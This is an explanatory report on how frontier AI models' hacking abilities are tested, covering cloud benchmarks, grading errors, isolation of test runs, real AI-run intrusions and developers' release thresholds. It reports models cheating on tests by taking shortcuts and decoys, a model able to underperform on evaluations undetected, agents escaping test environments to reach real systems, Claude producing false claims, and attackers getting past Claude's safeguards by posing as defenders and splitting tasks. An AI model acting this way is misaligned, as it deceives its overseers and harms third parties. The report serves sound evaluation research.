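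An imitation of a cloud service is cheap and easy to reset, but if it checks permissions slightly differently from the real service, it can allow attacks that should fail or block attacks that should work. A real account avoids this problem but costs money, which adds up if an agent starts a hundred machines. Evaluators must also control the agent tightly to follow the provider's rules, which generally let customers attack their own resources but not other customers or shared systems. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's agents try to break out into the cloud container they are running on, using keys they have access to.

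Real services also change. An evaluator can keep a phone on an old version by not updating it, but only the provider can keep a cloud service on an old version. If Amazon changes a permission check in June, evaluators can't give a model released in July the same test they gave earlier models.

Real accounts are still practical for large tests. *SIR-Bench* (2026) rebuilds past security incidents on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and launches each attack from a separate account so that it comes from outside. A language model expanded 129 incidents into 794 test cases by varying details such as names, regions and techniques. The cases test agents that investigate attacks, but the same method could supply targets for agents that carry them out.

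### AISI's attack on its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives the best evidence that agents can find a route through a real cloud system. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several models look for misconfigurations in a separate staging copy of its research platform on AWS. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

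AISI compared three methods:

| Method | Work for people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews the platform's source code | Least to set up, most overall | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
| An agent attacks the staging copy alone | Staff first build an automated test | Found a hidden route to other users' data |
| A security researcher directs the model and approves each action | A researcher takes part throughout | Found the same misconfiguration |

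The five-step route relied on a mistake in how the platform separated its users, and the victims didn't have to click or open anything. AISI's engineers could understand it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000. Neither figure includes staff time.

False alarms took up much of that time. An engineer who knew the code well found that some reports described deliberate trade-offs by AISI, and others described problems already prevented by other parts of the code, which the models had not checked. AISI concluded that the method that was easiest to start took the most human time overall. Attacking the staging copy gave clearer results, probably because engineers didn't have to investigate routes that failed there.

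Nobody had planted the route, so this result avoids the main weakness of The Last Ones. But it isn't a benchmark score, because AISI doesn't name the models or report the number of failed attempts or false alarms. It also tested only one platform, and the attacker already had a legitimate account. AISI does say that every model found something worth fixing, which suggests that finding such mistakes doesn't require the best model.

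The exercise also tested detection. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on credentials. Unit 42 notes that an agent with valid credentials operates as a legitimate user, which can make cloud intruders hard to spot.

### A demonstration with planted weaknesses

Unit 42 ran a test in an isolated Google Cloud environment with deliberate weaknesses. A supervising agent directed three specialist agents, and the only instruction was to copy sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. The agents broke into a web application, obtained the credentials of the role it ran under and found a dataset labelled "production".

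The provider refused to let the role read that dataset directly, but the role could export the data to a new storage area and change who had access to it. The agent gave itself access and copied the data. As with the volunteer, other permissions combined to give the same access as the missing read permission.

Unit 42 concludes that AI-driven cloud attacks have "reached functional maturity", which is too strong for one demonstration on planted weaknesses. It reports no success rate and doesn't name the models. People had to step in when the agents got stuck, for example on an address that a human could see was irrelevant. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks and advertises it on the same page.

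### Wiz's 20 cloud tasks

Wiz, another company that sells cloud security, has published scores for comparing models. *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, from February 2026, describes 257 challenges, of which 20 involve the cloud. In those 20, the agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting misconfigurations in AWS, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud or Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. A challenge counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

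The leaderboard, Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, gives results for different combinations of model and agent software. These are some of them, converted from percentages to cloud tasks solved out of 20:

| Model | In Claude Code | In Gemini CLI | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

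The best result is eight of 20 tasks, or 40%. With so few tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so the results are too imprecise to rank the leading models. The agent software does seem to matter, since Gemini 3 Pro solved between three and eight tasks depending on which software ran it.

These scores probably understate what agents could do by December 2026. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, either Astra model or any Mythos model. The runs were also short. Wiz set no time limit, but the combination with the best cloud score spent an average of 6.9 minutes per challenge across all categories. The Astra models worked for hours on Zero Energy. Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, a summary of its technical report, described cloud exploitation as "still out of reach" after the first round of tests. That description fits poorly with the result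 now listed for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from that round, which solved eight of the 20 cloud tasks.

Wiz ran the agents in containers without internet access, which seems to rule out live accounts with a provider. The cloud tasks therefore presumably use imitations of cloud services, and Wiz doesn't explain how closely these match the real ones.

Small cloud tests are also easy to score wrongly. In *Pentest Tests*, the blogger raesene gave models six Kubernetes scenarios. Some runs bypassed the intended task through Docker, which ran the test environment. The automatic grader also wrongly credited Kimi K2.7 Code with two successes because the text that marked a success had appeared in the model's own searches and reasoning.

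### Why tests of defenders don't fill the gap

Academic work on AI penetration testing has concentrated on targets other than the cloud. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) names gaining higher privileges on a machine, company networks and web applications as the three main specialised areas. SIR-Bench and the study of risky permission changes deal with the cloud, but from the defender's side.

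In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues gave agents read-only access to a live AWS environment and 28 questions a security team might ask, such as which identities can read a certain data store. Claude Code's answers covered 34% of what they should have, and Codex's covered 28%. A product from Sola Security, which ran the study, covered 55%.

Agents that score low here could still be good attackers. A defender who wants to protect the payment records needs a complete list of the identities that can read them, so Goldberg and colleagues rightly treat a partial list as inadequate. An attacker needs only one of those identities, so an agent that finds a third of them could fail the defender's task and still steal the records.

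### A flaw in the database software

Careful permissions don't help if the software that enforces them is flawed. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, GPT-6 Astra found a severe flaw in a widely used cloud-based database system. According to OpenAI's system card, the flaw lets someone who hasn't logged in read and change any data. If the conference company used that database, an attacker wouldn't need the volunteer's account or any other.

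Irregular's own post also describes a database flaw, but as a memory error in an open-source system. The error lets an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Neither company says whether the two descriptions refer to the same flaw.

The finding shows that Astra can discover serious new flaws in software that cloud customers depend on, but not that it can break into a cloud provider. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, so Astra presumably attacked a copy that Irregular controlled, without the monitoring and network barriers a provider might put around the live service.

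### What on-premises scores leave out

Cloud tests need to cover both identities and software, because real intrusions can begin with either. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives figures for two groups of incidents from the second half of 2025. In those handled by Google's security company Mandiant across major cloud and online software services, attackers first got in through identity problems, such as stolen credentials or a deceived help desk, in 83% of cases and through software flaws in 2%. In a sample of attacks on Google Cloud customers, flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5%, weak or missing credentials for 27.2% and misconfiguration for 21%.

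The two sets differ partly because they cover different victims. Mandiant's cases include online office and sales software, where the customer has no server to patch. The Google Cloud sample includes customers who run their own applications on rented machines. The mix can also change quickly. In the Google Cloud sample, third-party software flaws had accounted for only 2.9% six months earlier. A test builder who relied on one of these sets, or on old figures, would choose the wrong balance of tasks.

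Zero Energy has no cloud services, so it covers neither kind of cloud attack. Astra's successes there don't show whether it could take over an account at a cloud identity provider, which a company's staff use to log in to dozens of other services. They also don't show whether it could combine cloud permissions or avoid the provider's monitoring. Its ability to investigate unfamiliar systems would probably help. It might do better in the cloud, where it can look up what each account is allowed to do, or worse, if the provider has closed the attack routes that work in a company's own network.

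Evaluators could show these gaps by reporting the results and number of tasks separately for on-premises networks, cloud permissions, hosted software and phones. Suppose an agent solves 80% of 90 on-premises tasks and 20% of ten cloud tasks. Its overall score is 74%, which would mislead a company that keeps everything in the cloud. FrontierCyber's overall score has this problem because Irregular doesn't break it down by type of target.

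Wiz does report scores by category, so readers can spot errors in the totals. It says the overall score is the average of five categories, but for the four entries that use Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, the overall score is identical to the score for finding flaws in source code. The 39.2% listed for Opus 4.8 can't be the average, because its four published category scores would give at least 42.2% even if it scored zero in the fifth.

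## How can the scores mislead?

Readers can find the mistake in Wiz's totals by checking the arithmetic, but most errors in these tests are harder to see from outside. These errors can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is.

### Small numbers of runs

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. Its true success rate, meaning the share it would complete over a very large number of runs, could be well above or below 30%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out how far. If an agent succeeds in a share p of n runs, the 95% interval is

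(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For p = 0.3 and n = 10, the centre is about 36% and the margin about 25 percentage points, so the interval runs from 11% to 60%. Over many tests, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. A simpler textbook formula leaves out the terms with z² and would give no uncertainty at all for 12 successes in 12 runs.

| Result | Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
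|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Opus 5, early version, on The Last Ones | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| Codex, all exploits in CyberBinGym | 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| Codex, CyberBinGym flaws where data has the wrong type | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 39% |

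Luck can raise or lower a score, and more runs reduce its effect. Narrowing the first interval to about ten points on either side would take about 80 runs, which would cost $6,800 at the price AISI gave for one long run of Claude Opus 4.6. Results for small subgroups are the least reliable. Wijayadi and colleagues point out that one more success would raise the rate by 16.7 points in their smallest group but only 2.5 points in their largest.

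These intervals apply only to the cyber range tested. If AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from many hardened networks, Astra's record across networks would be one success out of one, with an interval from 21% to 100%. More runs on Zero Energy would not change that interval, but a success on a second network would raise its lower end to 34%.

### Runs that end too early

A run may fail only because the budget ran out, as AISI's results with larger token budgets suggest. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the source code of V8, Firefox's JavaScript engine SpiderMonkey or the Linux kernel, named a type of flaw, and allowed 90 minutes to write a PoC. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 67 of the 103 V8 tasks. It solved 22% of all the V8 tasks but 61% of those it finished. Codex with GPT-5.5 ran out of time only once and solved 48%.

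Lee and colleagues rank the agents by the share of all tasks solved, because every agent had the same 90 minutes. This compares agents fairly under a deadline, but 22% is a low estimate of what Opus 4.6 could do with more time. The 61% is probably too high, since an agent tends to finish the easier tasks first.

How much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on how quickly the developer's servers respond. In one CyberBinGym run, Claude Code spent about 116 minutes of its 2.1 hours waiting for the model's answers. Wijayadi and colleagues could not tell how much of that wait was reasoning and how much was delay in the service. Counting calls to the model instead can understate the work done, because a single call can start a lot of work. One of Codex's commands ran a decompiler for almost eight minutes.

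More time helps some models much more than others. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues raised the time limit for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview from two hours to six. Opus 4.6 had about 15 exploits after half an hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview kept adding exploits well past two hours, so the shorter limit understated its lead. A plot of successes against time or tokens shows whether a model was still improving when the test ended, in which case its final score is too low. A flat curve suggests that the model has reached its limit with those tools and instructions.

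Some agents give up before they use their full budget. Claude Opus 4.7 completed seven exploits on ExploitGym, while the older Opus 4.6 completed 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of only 14 minutes per task and, according to the logs, often decided early on that a flaw was not exploitable. A larger budget would not fix that, but different instructions might.

A single model's score also understates what someone with several models could do. Mythos Preview solved 157 ExploitGym tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, but they had only 91 in common, so together they solved 186.

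A model could also score low on purpose. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. A clean result from the monitors therefore can't rule out that Astra held back in its hacking tests, though the finding doesn't show that it did.

### Crashes with the wrong cause

An automated grader has to decide whether a PoC's crash came from the intended flaw. Suppose the badge program doesn't check the length of gu
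ests' names or company names, and the makers' patch fixes only the guests' names. A file with an overlong company name crashes both the old version and the new one. A grader that accepts any crash will accept this file, but one that requires the patch to stop the crash will reject it, even though the agent has found the same mistake in a place the makers overlooked.

Lee and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They ran each PoC on the vulnerable version, the patched version and the latest release, then had a language model read the crash reports and decide. They also reviewed the results by hand. For GPT-5.5 on the 137 Linux tasks, where the review found 106 valid solutions, the methods compare as follows:

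| Grading method | Tasks credited | Correctly credited | Wrongly credited | Valid solutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash of the vulnerable version | 116 | 106 | 10 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch and a clean exit after it | 52 | 50 | 2 | 56 |
| AI judge with results from all three versions | 102 | 99 | 3 | 7 |

Accepting any crash helps weaker agents most. On V8, it raised GPT-5.5 from 49 solved tasks to 58 and Opus 4.6 from 23 to 42. The strict before-and-after rule hurts the strongest agents most, and across all agents it rejected 204 of 464 valid solutions. Lee and colleagues note that CyberGym uses a similar rule. The effect must be smaller there, because a model can't score above 80% on a test that rejects almost half of its valid answers.

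The AI judge looked far better. It identified 451 of the 464 valid solutions and wrongly accepted only four invalid ones. All of its mistakes were on Linux. Lee and colleagues attribute its lack of mistakes on the two browser engines to crash reports that name the exact file and line.

OpenAI then ran the May 2026 version of the test, with 183 flaws in the same two engines, V8 and SpiderMonkey, and concluded that the public grader could not reliably determine whether the flaw in the target files had caused a crash. A crash report gives the file and line where a program failed, which may not be where the mistake is. In the badge program, an overlong name does its damage in `copy_name`, but the program may not crash until another function prints the guest list, and the report would then name the printing function.

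To test the cause more directly, OpenAI added a second agent that reads the log of the run, then checks whether fixing the target files stops the PoC from working. For the badge program, this agent would add the missing length check to `copy_name` and run the file again. If the crash disappeared, the missing check would be at least part of the cause. OpenAI shared the improvement with the test's maintainers.

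OpenAI had already published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol from the original grader, so those are not comparable with scores from the repaired one. OpenAI says the fault led to an "error ceiling", which suggests that the grader rejected some valid work and kept good models from reaching 100%. But it doesn't report how often the grader wrongly rejected or accepted work. It is also unclear why the builders' own review missed the problem. They tested agents no stronger than GPT-5.5, and newer models may write PoCs whose cause is harder to trace.

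### Flags and shortcuts

A flag is stronger evidence than a crash, but it doesn't show how the agent got it. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags but exploited the intended flaw in only 120 of those cases. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags and exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, so GPT-5.5 was much further behind on intended exploits than on flags.

Most of the other flags came from real hacking. Agents often found a more useful flaw close to the intended one and switched to it. More rarely, they decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Evaluators should count these runs when measuring whether an agent can break into a program, but not when measuring how dangerous a particular flaw is. Publishing scores with and without these runs serves both purposes.

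Other shortcuts, such as taking the flag from the test environment or copying a published exploit, reveal nothing about the target and always inflate the score. In *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, Doan and Anderson report that Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's builders, said the team had expected models to look for shortcuts and designed a way to detect them. OpenAI later tested for this behavior by placing decoys around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Shortcuts distort the results most on tasks like these, where an honest attempt would usually score zero.

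The remedy is to audit the log of each successful run, as Wijayadi and colleagues did, but this takes a lot of work. CyberBinGym had 26 successful runs, so if they were of average length, the audit covered about 6,400 tool calls. A test with thousands of successes would need a less laborious method.

Wang and colleagues used two AI judges, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and had people review the runs on which they disagreed. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs. On 58 runs that two experts had labelled, Codex was right about all 58 and Claude Code about 56. The sample included 28 exploits of unrelated flaws, and Claude Code's two mistakes were to accept two of these. Claude Code was the only judge for Anthropic's runs of Mythos Preview. If it made mistakes at the same rate there, about five of the model's 157 successes would be wrong, although a sample of 28 is so small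 that the number could be as high as 20. Even with 20 fewer successes, Mythos Preview would remain ahead of GPT-5.5.

### Tests with no known maximum

If half the tasks in a benchmark have no solution, a model that scores 40% has solved 80% of the tasks that can be solved. ExploitGym doesn't include a reference exploit for every task, because writing them all would be extremely difficult. The highest possible score is therefore unknown, though the lack of published solutions also limits contamination.

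In May 2026, the best model solved 157 of the 898 tasks, and all the experiments together solved 239. The other 659 could have been too hard for the models or impossible for anyone. By September, Astra solved 42.4% of a slightly smaller set, or about 368 tasks. At least 129 of these had not been solved in any of the May experiments, so many of the earlier failures were due to the models' limits. It is still unknown how many of the remaining 500 can be solved.

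Difficulty labels don't establish whether a model failed a task because of its own limits or because the task can't be solved. In both CyberBinGym and FrontierCyber, agents did better on some tasks rated harder than on tasks rated easier. Evaluators can instead report how many tasks any agent or person has ever solved, which sets a minimum for the highest possible score. They can also include some tasks with a known solution in every difficulty band, since failing those shows a real limit in the model.

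### Isolation and its cost

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident led developers to review old tests and isolate new ones more strictly.

Runs are hard to audit after the fact. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an automated search of 141,006 runs for signs of unintended internet access. The search found a few cases of unauthorised access to real systems, but it missed some records, and Anthropic found another case among them in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from outside its hacking tests. Nobody can read that many records, so the result depends on how well the software picks out the suspicious ones.

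Stricter isolation makes the tests safer but less like real attacks. For its tests of Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline and doesn't let agents install software during a run. A real attacker targeting the conference company could look up the registration website's software, read its manual and download tools. An agent in an isolated test can use only what it learned in training and what the evaluators put in the environment.

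Cutting off an agent's internet access can make it look weaker than it would be in practice. It also stops the agent from looking up published exploits, so comparing an online score with an offline one mixes two effects. Evaluators could restore some realism by supplying a stored copy of manuals, software packages and public flaw reports from a fixed date.

Anthropic suggests safeguards besides isolation, such as telling the agent explicitly which systems it may attack. This barely reduces realism, because a professional penetration test also starts with an agreed list of targets. Anthropic also recommends monitoring runs while they happen and holding test environments to the same security standard as any other system its models use. It says the field has yet to settle how to balance the realism of internet access against its risks.

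### Who can run a test

Outside researchers can't properly test most leading models without the developer's permission. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the model made no progress towards any exploit. The filters stopped 88% of the runs before the agent issued any commands. A researcher with an ordinary account would have measured the filters rather than the model's ability.

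The special-access programmes that Wang and colleagues used switch off filters, but a model can still decline a task because of its training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 times and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 23 times. Evaluators should report these refusals separately from failures.

Unequal access also distorts comparisons between developers. Lee and colleagues used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which was outside the programme that approves newer Claude models for offensive security work, so they compared GPT-5.5 with the older Opus 4.6. Their results compare those two models fairly, but a reader who took them as a comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic would underrate Anthropic.

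The strongest models are the hardest for outsiders to test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that block cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers first. Anthropic also blocks ordinary users of Opus 5 from searching binaries for flaws, which adds a barrier to binary-only tests.

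Developers have good reasons to limit access to their models, because the same access would help criminals. But these limits also mean a developer can decide who checks its results. Clear rules for admitting qualified researchers, including the company's critics, would reduce that problem without opening the models to everyone.

### Open and private tests

The fault in SEC-bench Pro is a good argument for open tests. OpenAI could find, repair and report it because the grader was public. If OpenAI's private test, Sandbox Bench, has a similar fault, only OpenAI can discover it. AISI found and disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, but outsiders had to rely on AISI to do so.

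Contamination is the main argument for private tests, as OpenAI's doubts about Astra's ExploitBench score illustrate. Keeping the tasks private also protects people who use software that still has the flaws.

Evaluators can publish the grader, the agent software and the method for building tasks, but keep the current tasks secret until the flaws have patches and a newer set is ready. Lee and colleagues designed their construction process to turn newly disclosed flaws into tasks, so others can use it to build a fresh set. AISI's Inspect Cyber offers a shared format for such tests, which would make it easier for a second evaluator to rerun a private test under an agreement. Outside auditors can also examine private records. For example, Anthropic has been preparing logs for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

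This mixed approach would catch most grader errors without revealing the answers. Until it is common, a finding is most convincing when public and private tests give the same result. Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on both public tests like ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro and private ones, so its lead doesn't depend on a single grader or set of tasks, though its exact scores are less certain.

### What a test report should state

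A reader can judge a score only if the report gives these details:

- the exact version of the model, its safeguards, the agent software and the tools
- what the agent received at the start, including any source code, hints, login details or internet access
- the limits on time, tokens and attempts, and how many runs reached them
- the number of tasks and runs, the success rate per run, the share of tasks solved at least once, and the uncertainty of each
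- which of the target's protections were switched on
- how the grader works, how often people checked it, and how many flags the audit rejected
- how many tasks have a known solution, and how many use flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends
- who built, ran and paid for the test, and who else can repeat it

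## What do the results say about real attacks and release decisions?

Even a test report with all these details describes only a test. News stories often run together three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model can carry out an attack | An agent takes over a copy of the conference company's network | A test with a reliable grader |
| People attack better with its help | A former volunteer with a grudge gets further with the model than without it | A trial that gives the model to some people and withholds it from others |
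| Organisations suffer more breaches | More companies of this kind lose payment records than a year earlier | Counts of breaches over time, and a way to tell which ones involved AI |

CyberBinGym and Zero Energy show what a model can do. Their results make it more plausible that a model helps people carry out better attacks, since anyone who can start an agent can use its skills. But that person still has to get access to the model, get past its safeguards and pick a target.

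The number of breaches also depends on defenders, who use the same models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says the model roughly doubled its predecessor's results when searching Firefox for flaws, and that each round of searching leaves fewer bugs to find. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, breaches could fall while test scores rise.

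### Do people attack better with AI?

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial by the research institute RAND, which AISI commissioned. In the trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), only half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were expert hackers. They attempted three complete attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026.

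AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a chain. Almost everyone failed the two harder chains with or without AI, so any benefit would have been hard to detect there. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

An 18-point gain can be real and still not be statistically significant in a trial this small. If AI raised novices' completion rate from 20% to 38%, a trial would need about 190 novices to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and this trial had fewer participants than that in total. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices.

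AI may also have helped with parts of an attack. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to a mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either.

The trial left safeguards in place, unlike most tests of ability. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times, so a criminal with an unrestricted model might gain more than the participants did.

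The participants used models that are now old: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial ended about three months before AISI reported the first completion of The Last Ones by a model. We can't tell from the trial how much a novice would gain from GPT-6 Astra, which can do much of the work itself.

More recent evidence comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concludes that high-risk users now differ from low-risk users in orchestration, or how well they combine models and tools into an automated attack, rather than in technical skill. This fits the idea that AI helps less skilled attackers, but the data include only people Anthropic caught and have no comparison group without AI.

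### Intrusions run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

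Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to exploitation, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

The campaign showed how attackers got around a model's safeguards, which a range with the safeguards off can't show. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security companies doing defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that the attack was visible only in the sequence of requests, and that a group could hide even that sequence by spreading the work across several AI providers.

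Claude also claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. In a range, an agent gets no flag for a false claim but loses little by making one. The real attackers had no grader, so they had to check Claude's claims themselves, which slowed them down, according to Irregular.

By autumn 2026, some attackers were leaving almost everything to AI agents. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who began attacking online shops on 25 September. According to Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions*, the hacker gave each agent an instruction of fewer than 100 characters, and the agents attacked more than 1,200 websites. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that they breached more than 100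 companies.

That is a success rate of roughly one in 12, which would be a low score in a benchmark. But Fagerland estimates that the AI use cost about $5,000 in total, or about $4 per website attacked, so an attacker can afford to fail most of the time. Successful attacks took an average of about 23 hours, longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, and nobody stopped them in time. A range without live defenders may therefore be a reasonably realistic model of many company websites.

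A breach in this campaign may mean much less than control of a whole network. SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances, said the hacker reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere, which makes farm machinery, found no evidence of access to sensitive data. Reuters couldn't establish whether the hacker stole anything.

Google reported a different system in November, after finding an attacker's unprotected server. The software on it, exploit_agent, compared programs before and after a security patch, wrote exploits for the flaws it found and launched them without human help, according to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. CyberBinGym's agents also compare the two versions of a program, so the attackers had automated something close to a benchmark task. Google says such tools give up stealth for speed and leave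 noisy traces, as Otto reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

Ordinary networks can also be taken over much faster than AISI's hardened range. In the attacks on PaperCut's print software, an intruder who probably used AI tools went from a first foothold to control of the Windows domain within minutes, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Astra took over five hours to reach a similar goal in its fastest run in Zero Energy.

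Some reports of autonomous attackers show only what the attacker intended. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an agent that was allowed to take up to 100,000 actions without approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* explains that they used a decoy AI service that didn't run the attacker's tools. The capture therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded.

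### Are breaches becoming more common?

These cases show that AI-run intrusions happen, but not how often, because companies publish the striking ones. WDBO reports that Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 misuse report are the most notable it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

TechRadar reports that Google recorded at least eight zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. The increase is consistent with AI making attacks easier, but better detection could also explain it, and the totals don't show which attackers used AI.

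More convincing evidence would come from following the same organisations, such as an insurer's customers, for several years and recording each breach and how the intruder got in. Even then, investigators would often struggle to tell an AI agent from a fast human using ordinary automated tools.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

Developers can't wait for such figures before each release, so they rely mainly on tests. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

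- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and it released the model two days later.

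OpenAI based this conclusion on all its tests together, but the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system match the first condition most closely. The browser attack took 29 hours, plus 12 for the official release. In the finished attack, opening a single file let Astra's code escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full administrator rights within 12 hours.

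The experts weren't allowed to steer the research. OpenAI notes that a specialist working with an agent normally chooses which part of a program to attack and keeps the agent away from dead ends, so without this rule the tests would have measured the specialist and the agent together.

Astra had the source code of both targets, a browser and an operating system, so the most decisive result didn't come from a binary-only test or a cyber range. SRE-Bench, the binary-only test in the same system card, doesn't include exploits, so even a perfect score could not have shown that Astra met either condition. Real attackers would have the same code if the browser and operating system are open source. We don't know how much longer Astra would have needed for a closed product, without the source code.

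OpenAI also had to generalise from two targets to "many" systems. Irregular's tests were evidence against that generalisation, since no attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. So the evidence strongly supports the claim that Astra can defeat some hardened software, but it supports the wording of the threshold less strongly.

A range is better suited to testing the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. AISI's results from Zero Energy partly support OpenAI's decision, which came three months earlier. Given a broad goal, Astra took over a hardened network, although the router error meant it did not have to make the first break-in.

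OpenAI is mainly worried about a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money an attacker would need. The hacking tests in the system card measure Astra working alone, not how much it helps an attacker. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much their models help attackers.

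OpenAI went ahead with the release after the model reached Critical because it judged its safeguards strong enough. When OpenAI tested whether the models could be tricked into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The release decision therefore depended as much on tests of the safeguards as on tests of ability.

### How other developers use the evidence

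Anthropic sets safeguards partly by comparing its models with one another. For example, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5. In November 2026, Anthropic kept Fable available to everyone and Mythos limited to organisations that apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

The system card for this model covers hacking in a separate chapter from the evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card, complains that decisions about those risks are "a function of vibes". He argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold without having said what result would count, though he says most of the decisions are good. The same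 complaint applies to OpenAI's step from two targets to many, although Mowshowitz wasn't writing about the hacking tests.

Anthropic's comparisons help decide which of two models needs stronger safeguards, but because they don't define an absolute threshold, they can't show when a model is too dangerous to release at all.

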